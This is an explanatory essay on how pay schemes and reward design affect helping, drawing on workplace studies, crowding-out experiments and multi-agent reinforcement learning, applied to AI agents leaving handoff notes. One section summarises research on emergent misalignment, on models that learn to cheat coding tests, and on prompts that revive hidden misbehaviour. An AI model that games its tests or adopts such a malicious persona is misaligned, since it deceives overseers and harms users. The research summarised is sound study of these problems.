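Lending a colleague a tool takes almost no time, but it may help that colleague win a promotion they both want. Drago and Garvey (1993), in *Incentives for Helping on the Job*, looked for this effect in a 1988 survey of non-supervisory employees at 23 Australian workplaces. Of the 2,066 people who received the questionnaire, 839 gave usable responses. Most worked in manufacturing.

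The study measured help by how often respondents said fellow employees refuse "to let other workers use their equipment, tools or machinery", so respondents did not have to judge their own helpfulness. Of the 723 respondents in the main analysis, 405 answered "never".

Drago and Garvey had no direct data on promotion prizes, so they estimated them from earnings. They first predicted each employee's earnings from schooling, occupation, job tenure and similar characteristics. To get a workgroup's expected prize, they took the members who earned more than predicted and multiplied their average excess by their share of the group. Members of groups with a larger expected prize lent tools less readily.

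Drago and Garvey estimated that, in groups with longer-serving members, raising the expected prize from about $30 to $63 a week would reduce the probability that fellow workers never refuse to lend from 51.5% to 41.6%. The probability would fall only to 47.3% if the estimate allowed for interactions with other features of the job. One of those features is whether supervisors can see who helps. As a rough indicator of this, they used survey data on whether workgroups met frequently with their supervisor to discuss targets. Larger prizes reduced helping less in groups that met often, though frequent meetings could also improve cooperation in other ways.

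Employees in groups with larger prizes were absent less, which suggests that the prizes increased individual effort. Resentment of unequal pay seems less likely to explain the drop in help, because the spread of wages within a group was not significantly related to lending.

The model predicted that piece rates (pay for each unit of one's own output) would reduce help, but in the longer-serving groups, help was more common where more workers were on piece rates. Raising the share of workers on piece rates from 16.5% to 30.1% raised the probability of never refusing from 51.5% to 63.2%. Drago and Garvey suggest that people who expect to work together for years can exchange favours, such as lending a tool today and borrowing one later. In the published version, Drago and Garvey (1998) still find less help where promotion incentives are strong, but report little effect from piece rates or profit-sharing.

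Individual reward for an agent is closer to a piece rate than to a promotion contest, because A loses nothing when B does well. The Australian results therefore don't give much reason to expect A to stop giving help that takes little effort. They are compatible with the laboratory experiments, because helping in those experiments took time from a paid task, while lending a tool would not have.

Grosch et al. (2022) compared a competitive bonus with a threshold payment in an experiment in Ghana. Competition reduced prosocial attitudes and contributions to a shared fund when winners were paid much more than losers. This fits the Australian finding that rivalry affects helping, and in this study the experimenters set the pay.

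The firms in the Australian survey chose their own promotion prizes, and Drago and Garvey acknowledge that a firm where helping is especially important may choose small prizes for that reason. Some of the correlation between large prizes and less helping may therefore come from firms matching their pay to the work, which would make large prizes look more harmful to helping than they are.

### Bicycle messengers in a game outside their job

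Training changes a model's behaviour even when no one is scoring that behaviour. The closest question for people is whether a pay scheme affects how they behave when it does not apply. Burks, Carpenter and Goette (2009), in *Performance pay and worker cooperation*, studied this with 252 bicycle messengers in San Francisco and four Swiss cities. Of these, 82% worked on commission, typically earning 40% to 45% of the revenue from each delivery. The others received hourly wages or shared a cooperative's revenue.

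Messengers on commission have a reason to compete for the best deliveries. They can influence which ones they get, for example by telling the dispatcher too early or too late that they have finished a job. Work may then go to a messenger who is further away.

Burks and colleagues had each messenger play a prisoner's dilemma with an anonymous fellow messenger. The two earned $30 each if both cooperated, but either could earn more by refusing while the other cooperated. Each messenger decided in advance how to respond if the other moved first and cooperated, and how to respond if the other moved first and refused. The researchers classed those who would refuse in both cases as egoists.

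The share of egoists was 12.5 percentage points higher in commission firms. Messengers on hourly wages and those who shared revenue did not differ significantly from each other. Messengers on commission also expected less cooperation from others and agreed less strongly that they try their best to help other messengers at work. Even so, 86% of the whole sample cooperated with a partner who had cooperated first, which means that at least four in five of those on commission did.

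Commission pay may have made some messengers more selfish, or selfish messengers may have preferred commission. To separate these explanations, Burks and colleagues looked only at messengers who could not choose how they were paid. Each Swiss city had only one type of firm, and newcomers in San Francisco could find work only at large firms, all of which paid commission. Among them, the difference in egoism was almost the same, at 11.5 points.

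That check is not conclusive. Zurich, Basel and Luzern had only commission firms, and Bern had a single messenger firm, which shared its revenue, so every messenger in the restricted sample who was not on commission must have worked for the Bern firm. Its pay scheme may explain why its messengers cooperated more, but so may its management, its history or the people it hired.

Burks and colleagues also say they cannot rule out screening, in which firms that do not pay commission take more care to hire cooperative people. They found no sign that the difference grew with time in the job. This counts against slow erosion but is consistent with either an early response to workplace norms or a difference that existed before hiring. An earlier version of the paper, *Performance Pay and the Erosion of Worker Cooperation* (Burks, Carpenter and Götte, 2006), attributed the difference mostly to the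 pay scheme.

Pay can affect who joins an organisation. *Selection Benefits of Below-Market Pay in Social-Mission Organizations* reports experiments on people's choice of employer, in which those attracted to social-mission organisations by the mission despite low pay cooperated better in teams than those attracted to similar organisations with higher pay. A before-and-after test on a model avoids this selection problem because the model does not choose whether to take part.

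An experiment by Johnson and others (2006), which Barnes and colleagues describe, provides better evidence that the effects of pay can persist. Teams performed a task under competitive individual pay, then switched to group pay for a second session. They continued to cooperate little and behaved much like teams that had stayed on competitive pay throughout. They resembled an agent whose policy has not yet adapted to a new reward. However, the first pay scheme made teammates compete, so the result may not apply to an agent whose reward ignores its teammates.

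### Shared values and rewards that nobody wrote down

Deckop, Mangel and Cirka (1999), in *Getting more than you pay for*, studied performance pay and extra-role behaviour, a near-synonym of citizenship behaviour, among employees in the utility industry. Performance pay was associated with less of this behaviour among employees whose values differed from their employer's, but not among those who shared their employer's values.

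A plausible reason is that someone who wants the organisation to do well still has a motive to help when only individual results earn a bonus. Similarly, Korsgaard et al. (2008) found that among people who were not especially concerned with others, helping in general depended on the expected return.

An employee's values are largely independent of the pay scheme and can keep the employee helping even when the bonus discourages it. Agent A may not have the same protection, because training can change whatever corresponds to values in A.

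On average, surveys show a slightly positive association between performance pay and discretionary help. The association is stronger in surveys where employees rate how closely their pay follows their performance, and about zero in those that measure what share of pay depends on performance. Employees who are happy with their employer may describe both the pay system and their own conduct favourably, which would produce a positive association even if pay had no effect on helping. *Does Performance-Related-Pay work?* (2023), a meta-analysis, reports smaller effects in experiments and in studies that use more than one source of data than in studies that use a single source.

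Informal rewards may also account for some of the association. *Rewarding Good Citizens* (2006) found that, among 440 employees in various workplaces, those who reported more citizenship behaviour towards the organisation also reported more promotions. Managers may have promoted them for it, but being promoted may also make people take a greater interest in the organisation. If managers do reward such behaviour, much of the help in human workplaces that researchers count as unrewarded is in fact rewarded, and it might be less common without the reward.

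Bergeron and colleagues, whose article Social Science Space (2012) summarises, question whether citizenship behaviour always benefits a career. They hypothesise that in organisations that judge people by outcomes, time spent on such behaviour comes at the expense of task performance. This is compatible with the link between such behaviour and promotion, because managers may reward the help they see, while other help only takes up time.

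Studies of employees whose managers notice their help therefore apply better to agents whose grader reads all their work than to agents scored only by automatic tests.

### A bonus for cooperating in a software company

An employer can also pay a bonus for cooperation itself. Deversi and Spantig (2026), in *Incentive and Signaling Effects of Bonus Payments*, tested this with 401 employees and 47 managers of a large software company. The employees played in groups of three. Each received ten tokens, worth €1 apiece, and could keep them or pay them into a common account. The experimenters multiplied the account by 1.5 and divided it equally, so an employee got back only half of each token contributed, but the group gained.

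Before the employees decided, a manager could give up five tokens to offer a three-token bonus to the group's highest contributor. With the bonus, contributions were 24% higher, and employees expected much more cooperation from their colleagues.

The bonus was small, but it could build on cooperation that was already there. In an earlier study at the same company, 369 employees had contributed 79% of their tokens on average without any bonus. A purely selfish employee who expected such generous colleagues would not try to outbid them, because contributing eight tokens costs four and the prize is only three. But for someone who already intends to contribute seven, the eighth costs only half a token and might win the bonus. Many of the company's employees also contribute more when they expect others to, so the higher expectations probably helped.

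Deversi and Spantig studied whether a bonus would backfire by suggesting that colleagues were otherwise selfish, and found no such effect. Employees tended to see the bonus as a reward for cooperation that the manager expected. A follow-up survey suggested that people are more likely to see a bonus this way in a cooperative workplace.

The participants already received performance pay in their real jobs. For 70% of them, the bonus depended on the company's stock-market performance, and for the rest it depended on individual targets. High cooperation can evidently exist alongside such incentives, but the experiment did not compare this workforce with one on fixed pay.

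In the game, the experimenters could count every token. For real work, the company intended to measure cooperation by the recognition awards that employees send one another on its intranet. A bonus based on those awards would cover only help that a colleague noticed and acknowledged. A warning that prevents a problem is harder to reward this way, because the person who receives it may never learn how much trouble it saved.

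## Crowding-out experiments and whether they apply to a trained model

In the laboratory experiments on pay, people may have helped less only because helping took time from paid work. Crowding out is instead a fall in people's willingness to do something for its own sake after someone introduces an outside incentive, and it may outlast the incentive. To tell the two apart, experimenters have to remove the incentive and keep measuring how much people help.

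### A fine for late parents

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, ran such an experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when a parent came late, a teacher had to stay with the child for no extra pay. For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six of the centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (a little under $3) for each child collected more than ten minutes late. A babysitter at the time earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Twelve weeks later the centres dropped the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks.

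| Late arrivals per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| First four weeks of the fine (5–8) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Remaining weeks of the fine (9–16) | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| After the fine (17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Each centre had about 34 children. At the centres that fined parents for being late, the share of late pick-ups rose from about 5% to about 11%, and it stayed at that level after the fine ended.

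The sample is small. A commenter on the blog post *freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024) points out that the counts vary a lot between centres and that four weeks is a short baseline. Even so, chance seems an unlikely explanation. Lateness rose by at least five arrivals a week in every fined centre and by less than one in every other centre. If the fine had done nothing, the random draw would have picked out exactly the six centres with the largest increases once in 210 times. (Two further centres dropped out of the study because their records were incomplete.)

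The same researchers repeated the experiment at ten more centres and reported similar results in a short preliminary note, *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005). Lateness rose again under the fine, and this time it rose further after the fine ended. The increase was larger among families that had often been late before the fine.

Online survey experiments, however, have not reproduced the effect. Respondents who read about a day-care fine said they would be late less often, and they returned to their earlier answers when the fine ended. Answers about an imaginary fine are weaker evidence than the behaviour of real parents, but small fines clearly don't always produce the effect.

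### Why the fine might have backfired

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say they cannot distinguish between them with their data. In one, the fine changes what parents believe about the owner, but nobody's motives change. The contract did not specify what would happen to parents who came late, so parents had to guess whether the owner might expel a child whose parents were late too often or would never go beyond a small charge. A parent who sees a 10-shekel fine concludes that the owner is lenient, and comes late more often if being late is worth more than 10 shekels. Cancelling the fine does not make the owner seem any stricter, so lateness stays high.

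The other explanation is that the fine changed how parents saw the situation. Before the fine, they saw a teacher who stayed late as doing them a favour, which decent people would not take advantage of. Afterwards, they saw it as a service with a price, and they could buy as much of it as they liked. Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", to explain why lateness did not fall again after the fine was removed. They acknowledge that needing three norms to explain three facts is not ideal.

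Only the second explanation is crowding out in the strict sense, so the most famous example of crowding out may instead be a case of parents learning something about the owner.

The same article describes an experiment in which changed perceptions seem a more likely explanation. Four groups received 60 shekels each for taking part and then answered 50 questions from an IQ test. Three of the groups were also promised 0.10, 1 or 3 shekels per correct answer. The group promised 0.10 shekels did worse than all the others, including the group that heard nothing about payment for answers. Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that mentioning a payment can lead people to treat something they felt they owed the experimenter as a market exchange.

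### Rewards for activities people already enjoy

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether rewards have this effect in general. In the classic design, participants do something they already like, and one group receives a reward for it. The experimenters then withdraw the reward and see who carries on. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* describes early experiments in which participants solved puzzles, wrote headlines for a student newspaper, or, in the case of nursery-school children who had shown the most interest in drawing, drew pictures. The rewarded groups did less of the activity afterwards than the unrewarded groups.

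A 1999 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many experiments) by Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan concluded that rewards caused widespread harm to intrinsic motivation. Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) replied with their own meta-analysis, *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*. It found harm only for interesting activities, and only when the reward was tangible, announced beforehand and loosely tied to how well people did. Praise increased interest, and so did rewards for dull tasks. Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001) responded in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* that the new analysis appeared to repeat errors from earlier analyses by Cameron's group.

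The two sides disagree most about rewards for doing well. Cameron and colleagues find that these rewards leave interest unchanged or raise it. Under the opposing theories, as *The effect of choice and reward on motivation and performance* describes them, such rewards are especially controlling and so especially harmful. This matters for agents because a score from automatic tests depends entirely on performance. If a trained model did resemble a person here, the two sides would predict conflicting effects.

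Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, combined 183 samples covering 212,468 people in schools, workplaces and sport. Intrinsic motivation (doing something because it is enjoyable or worthwhile in itself) predicted performance whether or not there were incentives, with correlations of about 0.21 to 0.45. It predicted performance less strongly when an incentive depended directly on performance. Cerasoli and colleagues describe this as a kind of crowding out, but it does not show that anybody enjoyed the work less. If everyone is working hard for a bonus, differences in enjoyment will affect the results less.

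They also found that intrinsic motivation predicted the quality of work better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted its quantity. This is a reason to worry about the parts of a job that aren't measured. But they criticise the older experiments for relying on tasks that were fun from the start, which many tasks at school and work are not. Writing a handoff note is probably one of the less enjoyable parts of programming.

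### Incentives for cooperation

Studies of incentives for cooperation come closer to agent A's note. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes surveyed fifty experiments on incentives meant to promote contributions to a shared good and similar behaviour in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (2012). They found crowding out to be common, but they counted it whenever an incentive achieved less than it would among entirely selfish people, even if cooperation rose. For example, if a bonus would make selfish people contribute three more tokens each but makes real people contribute only one more, it has crowded out some of their goodwill.

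Bowles and Polanía-Reyes propose four mechanisms:

- People learn something from an incentive about whoever introduced it, as parents may have done from the fine.
- An incentive changes how they see the situation and what behaviour seems appropriate in it.
- People who dislike being controlled resist.
- Incentives affect how people acquire new preferences over time.

Well-designed fines and subsidies can also strengthen people's existing motives. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes find this effect, called crowding in, less often than crowding out. The software company's bonus for cooperation is a plausible example of crowding in.

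### Paying for the fix and losing the note

In most of these experiments, the incentive applies to the behaviour being studied. For example, parents paid for being late, and the experimenters counted late arrivals. Agent A is rewarded for its fix, but the question here is whether it still writes a note. If the findings on intrinsic motivation applied directly, A would lose interest in fixing bugs once nobody runs the tests, whereas developers worry about its notes. The reward could reduce note-writing in this way only if it changed how A approaches the whole job. The study of bicycle messengers tested for that kind of spillover in people, with inconclusive results.

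A closer match would be a developer who rewards notes for a while and then stops. The human findings and the mathematics of training give different predictions for this case. Suppose A starts by writing notes in 80% of attempts, and a reward of 0.2 per note, with a drift penalty of $\beta=0.1$, raises this to about 97% at the optimum. The developer then stops rewarding notes and continues training on test results. If the penalty still measures drift from the original model, the optimum returns to 80%. If there is no penalty and writing notes doesn't reduce A's reward, training doesn't systematically change how often A writes them, and A should stay near 97%. By contrast, people whose goodwill had been crowded out would end up below 80%.

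A length penalty could also push A below 80%, so the experiment needs a second copy that never received a reward for notes but otherwise went through the same training. If the copy that was once rewarded for notes writes fewer of them than the second copy across several pairs of training runs, something resembling crowding out has happened. The theory of policy-gradient training gives no reason to expect that result.

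Very small rewards also affect people and trained models differently. Paying people a tenth of a shekel made them do worse than paying them nothing. In training, a tiny reward for writing notes can only increase note-writing on average, and under GRPO it may do so as strongly as a large reward.

### What a model in training cannot do

An employee who hears about a bonus interprets it and then decides how to act. Agent A can be trained on a reward without knowing that the reward exists, so it need not have any offer to interpret or resent. Most of the mechanisms that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes list therefore cannot apply to it literally.

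A worker may resent a bonus as an attempt at control, but nothing in the update that trains a model on task rewards corresponds to that resentment. A model that learned from human writing may well produce resentful text when a prompt describes heavy surveillance, but it would be responding to the prompt rather than to the training reward.

The idea that incentives affect how people acquire preferences seems closer to A's case, since training does change what A tends to do. But unless we know which preferences change and in which direction, the idea is too general to be useful, because it would fit a fall in note-writing as well as a rise.

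An agent can infer something about the person offering an incentive only if it can read about the incentive. A researcher could use A's prompt to offer a very small bonus for writing notes, then check whether A writes fewer notes than it does with no bonus, just as the people promised a tenth of a shekel did worse than those promised nothing. The limited evidence points the other way, because a small bonus led some of the models that Yadav and colleagues tested to share more information. Whatever the result, the experiment would test the effect of a payoff described in a prompt, not of a reward used in training.

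### Training that changes how a model sees its role

That leaves the change in how people see a situation, and experiments on models have found something similar. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model (training it further) on examples of insecure code made it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. One interpretation is that the model learns to play a generally malicious character, and that writing insecure code is only one sign of that character.

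If so, the effect should depend on what the bad code implies about the character. In the original experiments, models trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes did not show the broader misbehaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), working at the AI company Anthropic, found that models that learned through reinforcement learning to cheat on coding tasks, getting a high score without properly doing the work, also began to misbehave elsewhere. The misbehaviour spread much less when the training prompt described the cheating as permitted. This technique, called inoculation prompting, changes only how the rewarded act is described. Similarly, parents in the day-care case may have first seen late pick-up as an imposition on staff and later seen the same act as a service they were paying for.

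Later results weaken the resemblance. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models trained on insecure code under a prompt that called them malicious behaved normally by default. But a prompt such as "You are evil" easily brought the misbehaviour back, and one about writing code did so to some degree. The training had therefore tied the misbehaviour to certain contexts without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that even a prompt with the opposite meaning could bring it back if it was similar in form to the inoculation prompt. A person told that something is forbidden does not normally take this as permission. Part of the effect therefore seems to depend on how closely a prompt resembles the training prompts, and does not require the model to have understood that the act was allowed.

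Dubiński and colleagues also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When a fifth of the examples were insecure code, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave bad answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but this rose to 22.3% when a prompt told it to format its answers as code. Further training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code did not remove the problem. An agent could similarly stop leaving notes when its task looks like a training task, with a test suite and a bug report, yet still write good ones when a researcher asks about teamwork in a chat window. Anyone measuring $h_0$ and $h_1$ would have to do it in both settings.

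These experiments concern plainly bad acts, and most used example answers instead of rewards. Leaving out a note is much milder. A competent programmer in a hurry might do it, so it implies little about character, and training on such omissions may not change other behaviour.

Still, a developer could test the idea by training two copies of A with the same tests and the same length penalty, strong enough that both stop writing notes. One copy's prompt doesn't mention notes, while the other's explains that no colleague will take over the code in this exercise, so a note is unnecessary. Afterwards both copies get ordinary tasks, without the explanation or the penalty, and agent B takes over their work. If A's picture of its role matters, the copy that had the explanation should leave more usable notes, although both earned rewards by the same rule. If only the reward matters, the copies should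 not differ consistently. The results of Dubiński and colleagues suggest also testing the second copy with a prompt saying that a colleague will take over this time and that a note is necessary, because the resemblance to its training prompt might be enough to make it leave the note out.

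## Agents that learn cooperation from nothing in simulated worlds

Before language models became agents, researchers studied cooperation by training small neural networks to play simple video games. These networks started with random weights and learned only from reward. Their first moves were random, so any organised cooperation came from the training.

### Cleaning a river so that apples can grow

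One of these games, Cleanup, resembles the upkeep of a shared codebase. Five agents move around a grid with an apple field and, some distance away, a river that waters it. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it eats and nothing for any other useful act. Waste keeps entering the river. Apples grow more slowly as it builds up, and stop growing once it covers 40% of the river. Each game starts at that point, so no agent can earn anything until one of them goes to the river and cleans it.

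Cleaning differs from agent A's note in two ways. It takes time that an agent could spend eating, so helping can reduce its own reward. Cleaning may also raise that reward slightly, because the cleaner may eat some of the apples that grow as a result, but only later and after the other four agents have taken their share.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, trained groups of five agents on individual reward with a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and the groups failed to reach a good collective outcome. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, rebuilt the game, used a different algorithm and got the same result, with an average return of zero. Their agents cleaned about 9 river tiles under individual reward, compared with about 110 when every agent received the whole group's reward. In this version, apples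 grow only if at least three agents clean, so the first agent to clean gains nothing.

### A penalty for unequal outcomes

Hughes and colleagues then changed the reward. They borrowed a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed in 1999 to describe people who dislike unequal outcomes:

$$U_i=r_i-\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j-r_i,0)-\frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i-r_j,0).$$

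Here $r_i$ is what agent $i$ earned and $N$ is the number of agents. The first deduction applies when others have earned more than agent $i$, and the second when agent $i$ has earned more than others. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these envy and guilt. Agents eat apples at different moments, so the comparison uses running totals in which older apples count for less. The best results came with $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=0.05$.

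Suppose one agent's running total is 4 and the other four agents are at 0. With $\beta=0.05$, the guilt term subtracts 0.2 from its reward at every step until the gap narrows. Cleaning narrows the gap quickly because it makes apples grow for the others to eat.

When all five agents had the guilt term, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group collected a lot of reward. The envy term did not help in Cleanup, but it did in a second game, Harvest, where apples grow back faster if other apples are nearby and never grow back in an area that agents have stripped bare. Agents in both games can fine one another, which takes 1 reward from the agent that imposes the fine and 50 from its target. In Harvest, one agent with the envy term was enough to restrain the other four by fining those that ate too much, though the fines wasted a lot of reward.

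When the experimenters delayed the deductions, the benefit disappeared. The guilt term seems to have worked because it lowered an agent's reward at once, whereas a dirty river lowers it only after a while.

The guilt term makes an agent's training reward depend on how many apples the others eat, which indirectly rewards cleaning, so this is not evidence of cooperation without reward. Agents with the guilt term were also easy to exploit, and cooperation succeeded only when most of the group had it.

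A smaller experiment by Hughes and colleagues is closer to agent A's note. Two agents sit in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The richer agent can press a button that adds apples to the other room without reducing its own supply. Agents trained on individual reward behaved like a purely selfish player, who would never press it. Agents with the guilt term pressed it significantly more often. In theory, policy-gradient training does not systematically discourage help that doesn't reduce the helper's reward, but going to the button presumably took time away from eating, and even a small delay lowers the value of the remaining apples.

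### Scarcity, larger networks and patience

A year earlier, in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents in two other games. In one of them, Gathering, both agents eat apples and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove an agent from the game for a while. Hits earn no reward, but removing the other agent leaves the shooter alone with the apples. Agents learned to fire more often when apples grew back slowly and when a removed rival stayed away for longer.

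In Wolfpack, two wolves chase their prey. Both earn a reward if they are close together when one of them catches it. The wolves hunted together more when this reward was larger relative to the reward for a lone catch.

Larger networks attacked more in Gathering but cooperated more in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that larger networks were better at learning the harder behaviour in each game. In Gathering, aiming at a moving rival is harder than eating apples peacefully, and in Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone. Greater capability can therefore increase or decrease cooperation. This is another reason not to generalise from a single game in which a stronger language model, such as o3, helps less than a weaker one.

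Agents that gave more weight to future rewards cooperated less in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because an agent that removes a rival by shooting it benefits only later, when it has the apples to itself.

### When team reward discourages a team member

An obvious way to encourage cooperation in Cleanup is to reward every agent with the group's total. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), this raised the total, but in every solution that scored above 20 points, at least one agent collected no reward itself. That agent may not have been idle, since one that cleaned the whole time would also eat no apples.

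Sometimes a team member does stop contributing. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call this the lazy agent problem and illustrate it with two football players whose shared reward is the number of goals. If one player becomes a better scorer first, the team does worse on average when the weaker player shoots than when the stronger one does, so the weaker player learns not to shoot. It then gets no practice and stays weak.

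The word "lazy" is misleading because team reward discourages the agent's early, clumsy attempts, even if the agent neither prefers idleness nor gains anything by it. The same could happen to agent A. If its first notes are confusing and B does worse after reading them, training A on a reward that includes B's result will teach it to stop writing notes before it has learned to write good ones.

Credit assignment is a second problem, because an agent can receive a reward for something a teammate did out of its sight. Sunehag and colleagues call these spurious rewards.

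### Splitting the team's value between agents

As a remedy, Sunehag and colleagues propose value decomposition, which keeps the team reward but changes how agents learn from it. Each agent has a network that estimates the value of every available action, meaning the total future reward expected after taking it. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Training changes these estimates rather than adjusting action probabilities directly.

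1. Each network estimates the value of its own agent's action, using only what that agent has seen and done.
2. The algorithm adds these estimates to get a value for the whole team, $Q \approx \sum_i \tilde Q_i(h^i,a^i)$, where $h^i$ is agent $i$'s history and $a^i$ its action.
3. It compares this sum with the reward the team actually received plus the estimated value of what comes next.
4. It adjusts all the networks together to reduce the difference.
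5. After training, each agent simply picks the action that its own network rates highest. This also maximises the sum, so the team doesn't need a central controller.

Nobody has to label which agent earned which reward. In Fetch, one of the test games, the team gets 3 points when an agent picks up an object and 5 when it brings the object back. Suppose agent 1 delivers an object while agent 2 is walking down a corridor and can't see the delivery. At first, both agents' reward estimates rise. But agent 2 will also walk down that corridor many times when agent 1 delivers nothing. The sum of the two estimates is then too high, so both fall. Only agent 1's observations distinguish the two cases, so its estimate ends up about 5 points higher when it delivers, while agent 2's is the same in both. In the trained agents, the estimates had largely separated in this way, and an agent's estimate rose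 just before its own delivery.

Sunehag and colleagues compared the methods on seven tasks, with ten training runs for each. Value decomposition did much better than either training the agents separately on team reward or using one central network to control both. But in a version of Fetch with a single narrow corridor, one agent still became lazy unless the two networks shared weights. Sharing weights makes anything one agent learns available to the other, so neither falls behind.

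Sharing weights can hurt when agents need different roles. In Checkers, the team gains 10 points when one agent eats an apple and loses 10 when it eats a lemon. When the other agent eats them, the team gains or loses only 1. The second agent should therefore eat the lemons that block the way and leave the apples to its teammate. Shared weights caused difficulties here because the two agents' rewards differ so much in size.

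Value decomposition also helped little in Guo and colleagues' Cleanup experiments, where agents cleaned about 14 tiles, hardly more than under individual reward. Guo and colleagues suggest that adding up separate estimates cannot represent complex interactions between agents. Cleanup has such an interaction, because one agent's cleaning is worth little unless at least two others also clean.

### Team spirit in Dota 2

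OpenAI also had to choose between individual and team reward when it trained OpenAI Five, a group of five networks that play the video game Dota 2 as a team. As OpenAI (2018) describes, the networks started with random weights and had no channel for sending messages to one another. A setting named team spirit, written $\tau$, mixed each agent's own reward $\rho_i$ with the team's average $\bar\rho$:

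$$r_i=(1-\tau)\rho_i+\tau\bar\rho.$$

The table shows how much one unit of reward contributes to an agent's training reward, depending on whether the agent or a teammate earned it.

| Team spirit | Earned by the agent itself | Earned by a teammate | Teammate's weight relative to own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |

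OpenAI wanted the agents to eventually play for the team, but a low team spirit setting gave them a clearer signal while they were still learning to fight. In a small comparison reported in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), agents with a team spirit of 0 improved fastest at the very start, but those with 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them. The comparison covered only early training, so it didn't test OpenAI's hypothesis that 1 would be best later. In the main run, OpenAI gradually raised the setting from 0.3 to 1. A second run reached the same level of skill with a setting of only 0.8.

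The professional commentator Blitz, who played against an early version of OpenAI Five, said that it felt like "five selfless players". The agents may have played that way, but their reward encouraged it. At a team spirit of 1, an agent's reward was the same whether it or a teammate collected the gold. Even at 0, all five agents received the rewards for winning and for destroying enemy towers.

### How much reward agents need to share

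Later work measures how much reward sharing a game requires. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) estimates the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while the group still overcomes the dilemma. Guo and colleagues varied how much weight an agent's reward gives to another agent's earnings relative to its own, from 0 (individual reward) to 1 (full team reward). The table gives the average return in four of their games.

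| Game | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Mining, where gold needs several agents | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Harvest on an open map | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Giving tokens that gain value when passed on | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In Cleanup, even a small weight on others' earnings greatly improved the outcome, and a weight of one half did much better than full team reward. Guo and colleagues attribute the worse result under full team reward to laziness and the difficulty of credit assignment. But agents cleaned about as much under full team reward as under the best weighting (110 tiles compared with 107), so any laziness probably affected collecting apples, not cleaning.

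The best weight for team reward depends on the task. In the mining game, a weight of 0.25 worked nearly as well as any higher weight. The token game needed full team reward, and a weight of 0.75 reduced the return by a third. A developer who wants agents to help one another therefore can't just copy the weight that worked in a different task.

### When individual reward is enough

Agents trained on individual reward can sometimes cooperate. Geng and colleagues (2026) extend their analysis of repeated games to games in which helping benefits the helper through a shared environment, through reputation or within a group. In all of these games, a cooperative arrangement is stable if, in every situation, each agent's part in it brings more expected future reward than any other action. Learners already close to such an arrangement tend to stay there.

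The environmental game resembles a two-player Cleanup. Helping costs the helper $c$ and gives the other agent $b_A$ while the environment is in good condition, but only $b_B$ after it has degraded. Any refusal degrades the environment for the next round, and mutual help restores it. An agent that refuses once saves $c$ immediately. If both agents help in the next round, it then receives $b_B$ instead of $b_A$. Refusing therefore doesn't pay if

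$$\gamma\,(b_A-b_B)>c,$$

where $\gamma$ is again the weight on the next round's reward. With benefits of 5 and 2 and a cost of 1, any $\gamma$ above one third is enough.

In a group of $k$ agents, each contribution is multiplied by $r_A$ in a good environment or $r_B$ in a degraded one, and the members divide the result equally. The more members refuse to contribute, the more likely the environment is to degrade. Cooperation by everyone is stable if

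$$k<r_A+\gamma\,(r_A-r_B),$$

provided that $\gamma(r_A-r_B)$ is at least 1. With multipliers of 2.8 and 1.2 and $\gamma$ close to 1, the limit is about 4.4, so a group of four can sustain cooperation but a group of five can't. The reason is that each member has less influence on the environment as the group grows. In simulations, groups of three learned to cooperate, and cooperation became less common in larger groups.

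Reputation can sustain cooperation even if agents never meet the same partner again. Agents help partners with a good reputation and refuse those with a bad one. If an agent sees its partner's reputation with probability $q$, this strategy is stable when $\gamma q>c/b$. If a note lowers A's reward by 0.05 and raises the next agent's by 0.2, $\gamma q$ must exceed one quarter. But as with repeated play, A's training attempt usually ends too soon for its reputation to affect its reward.

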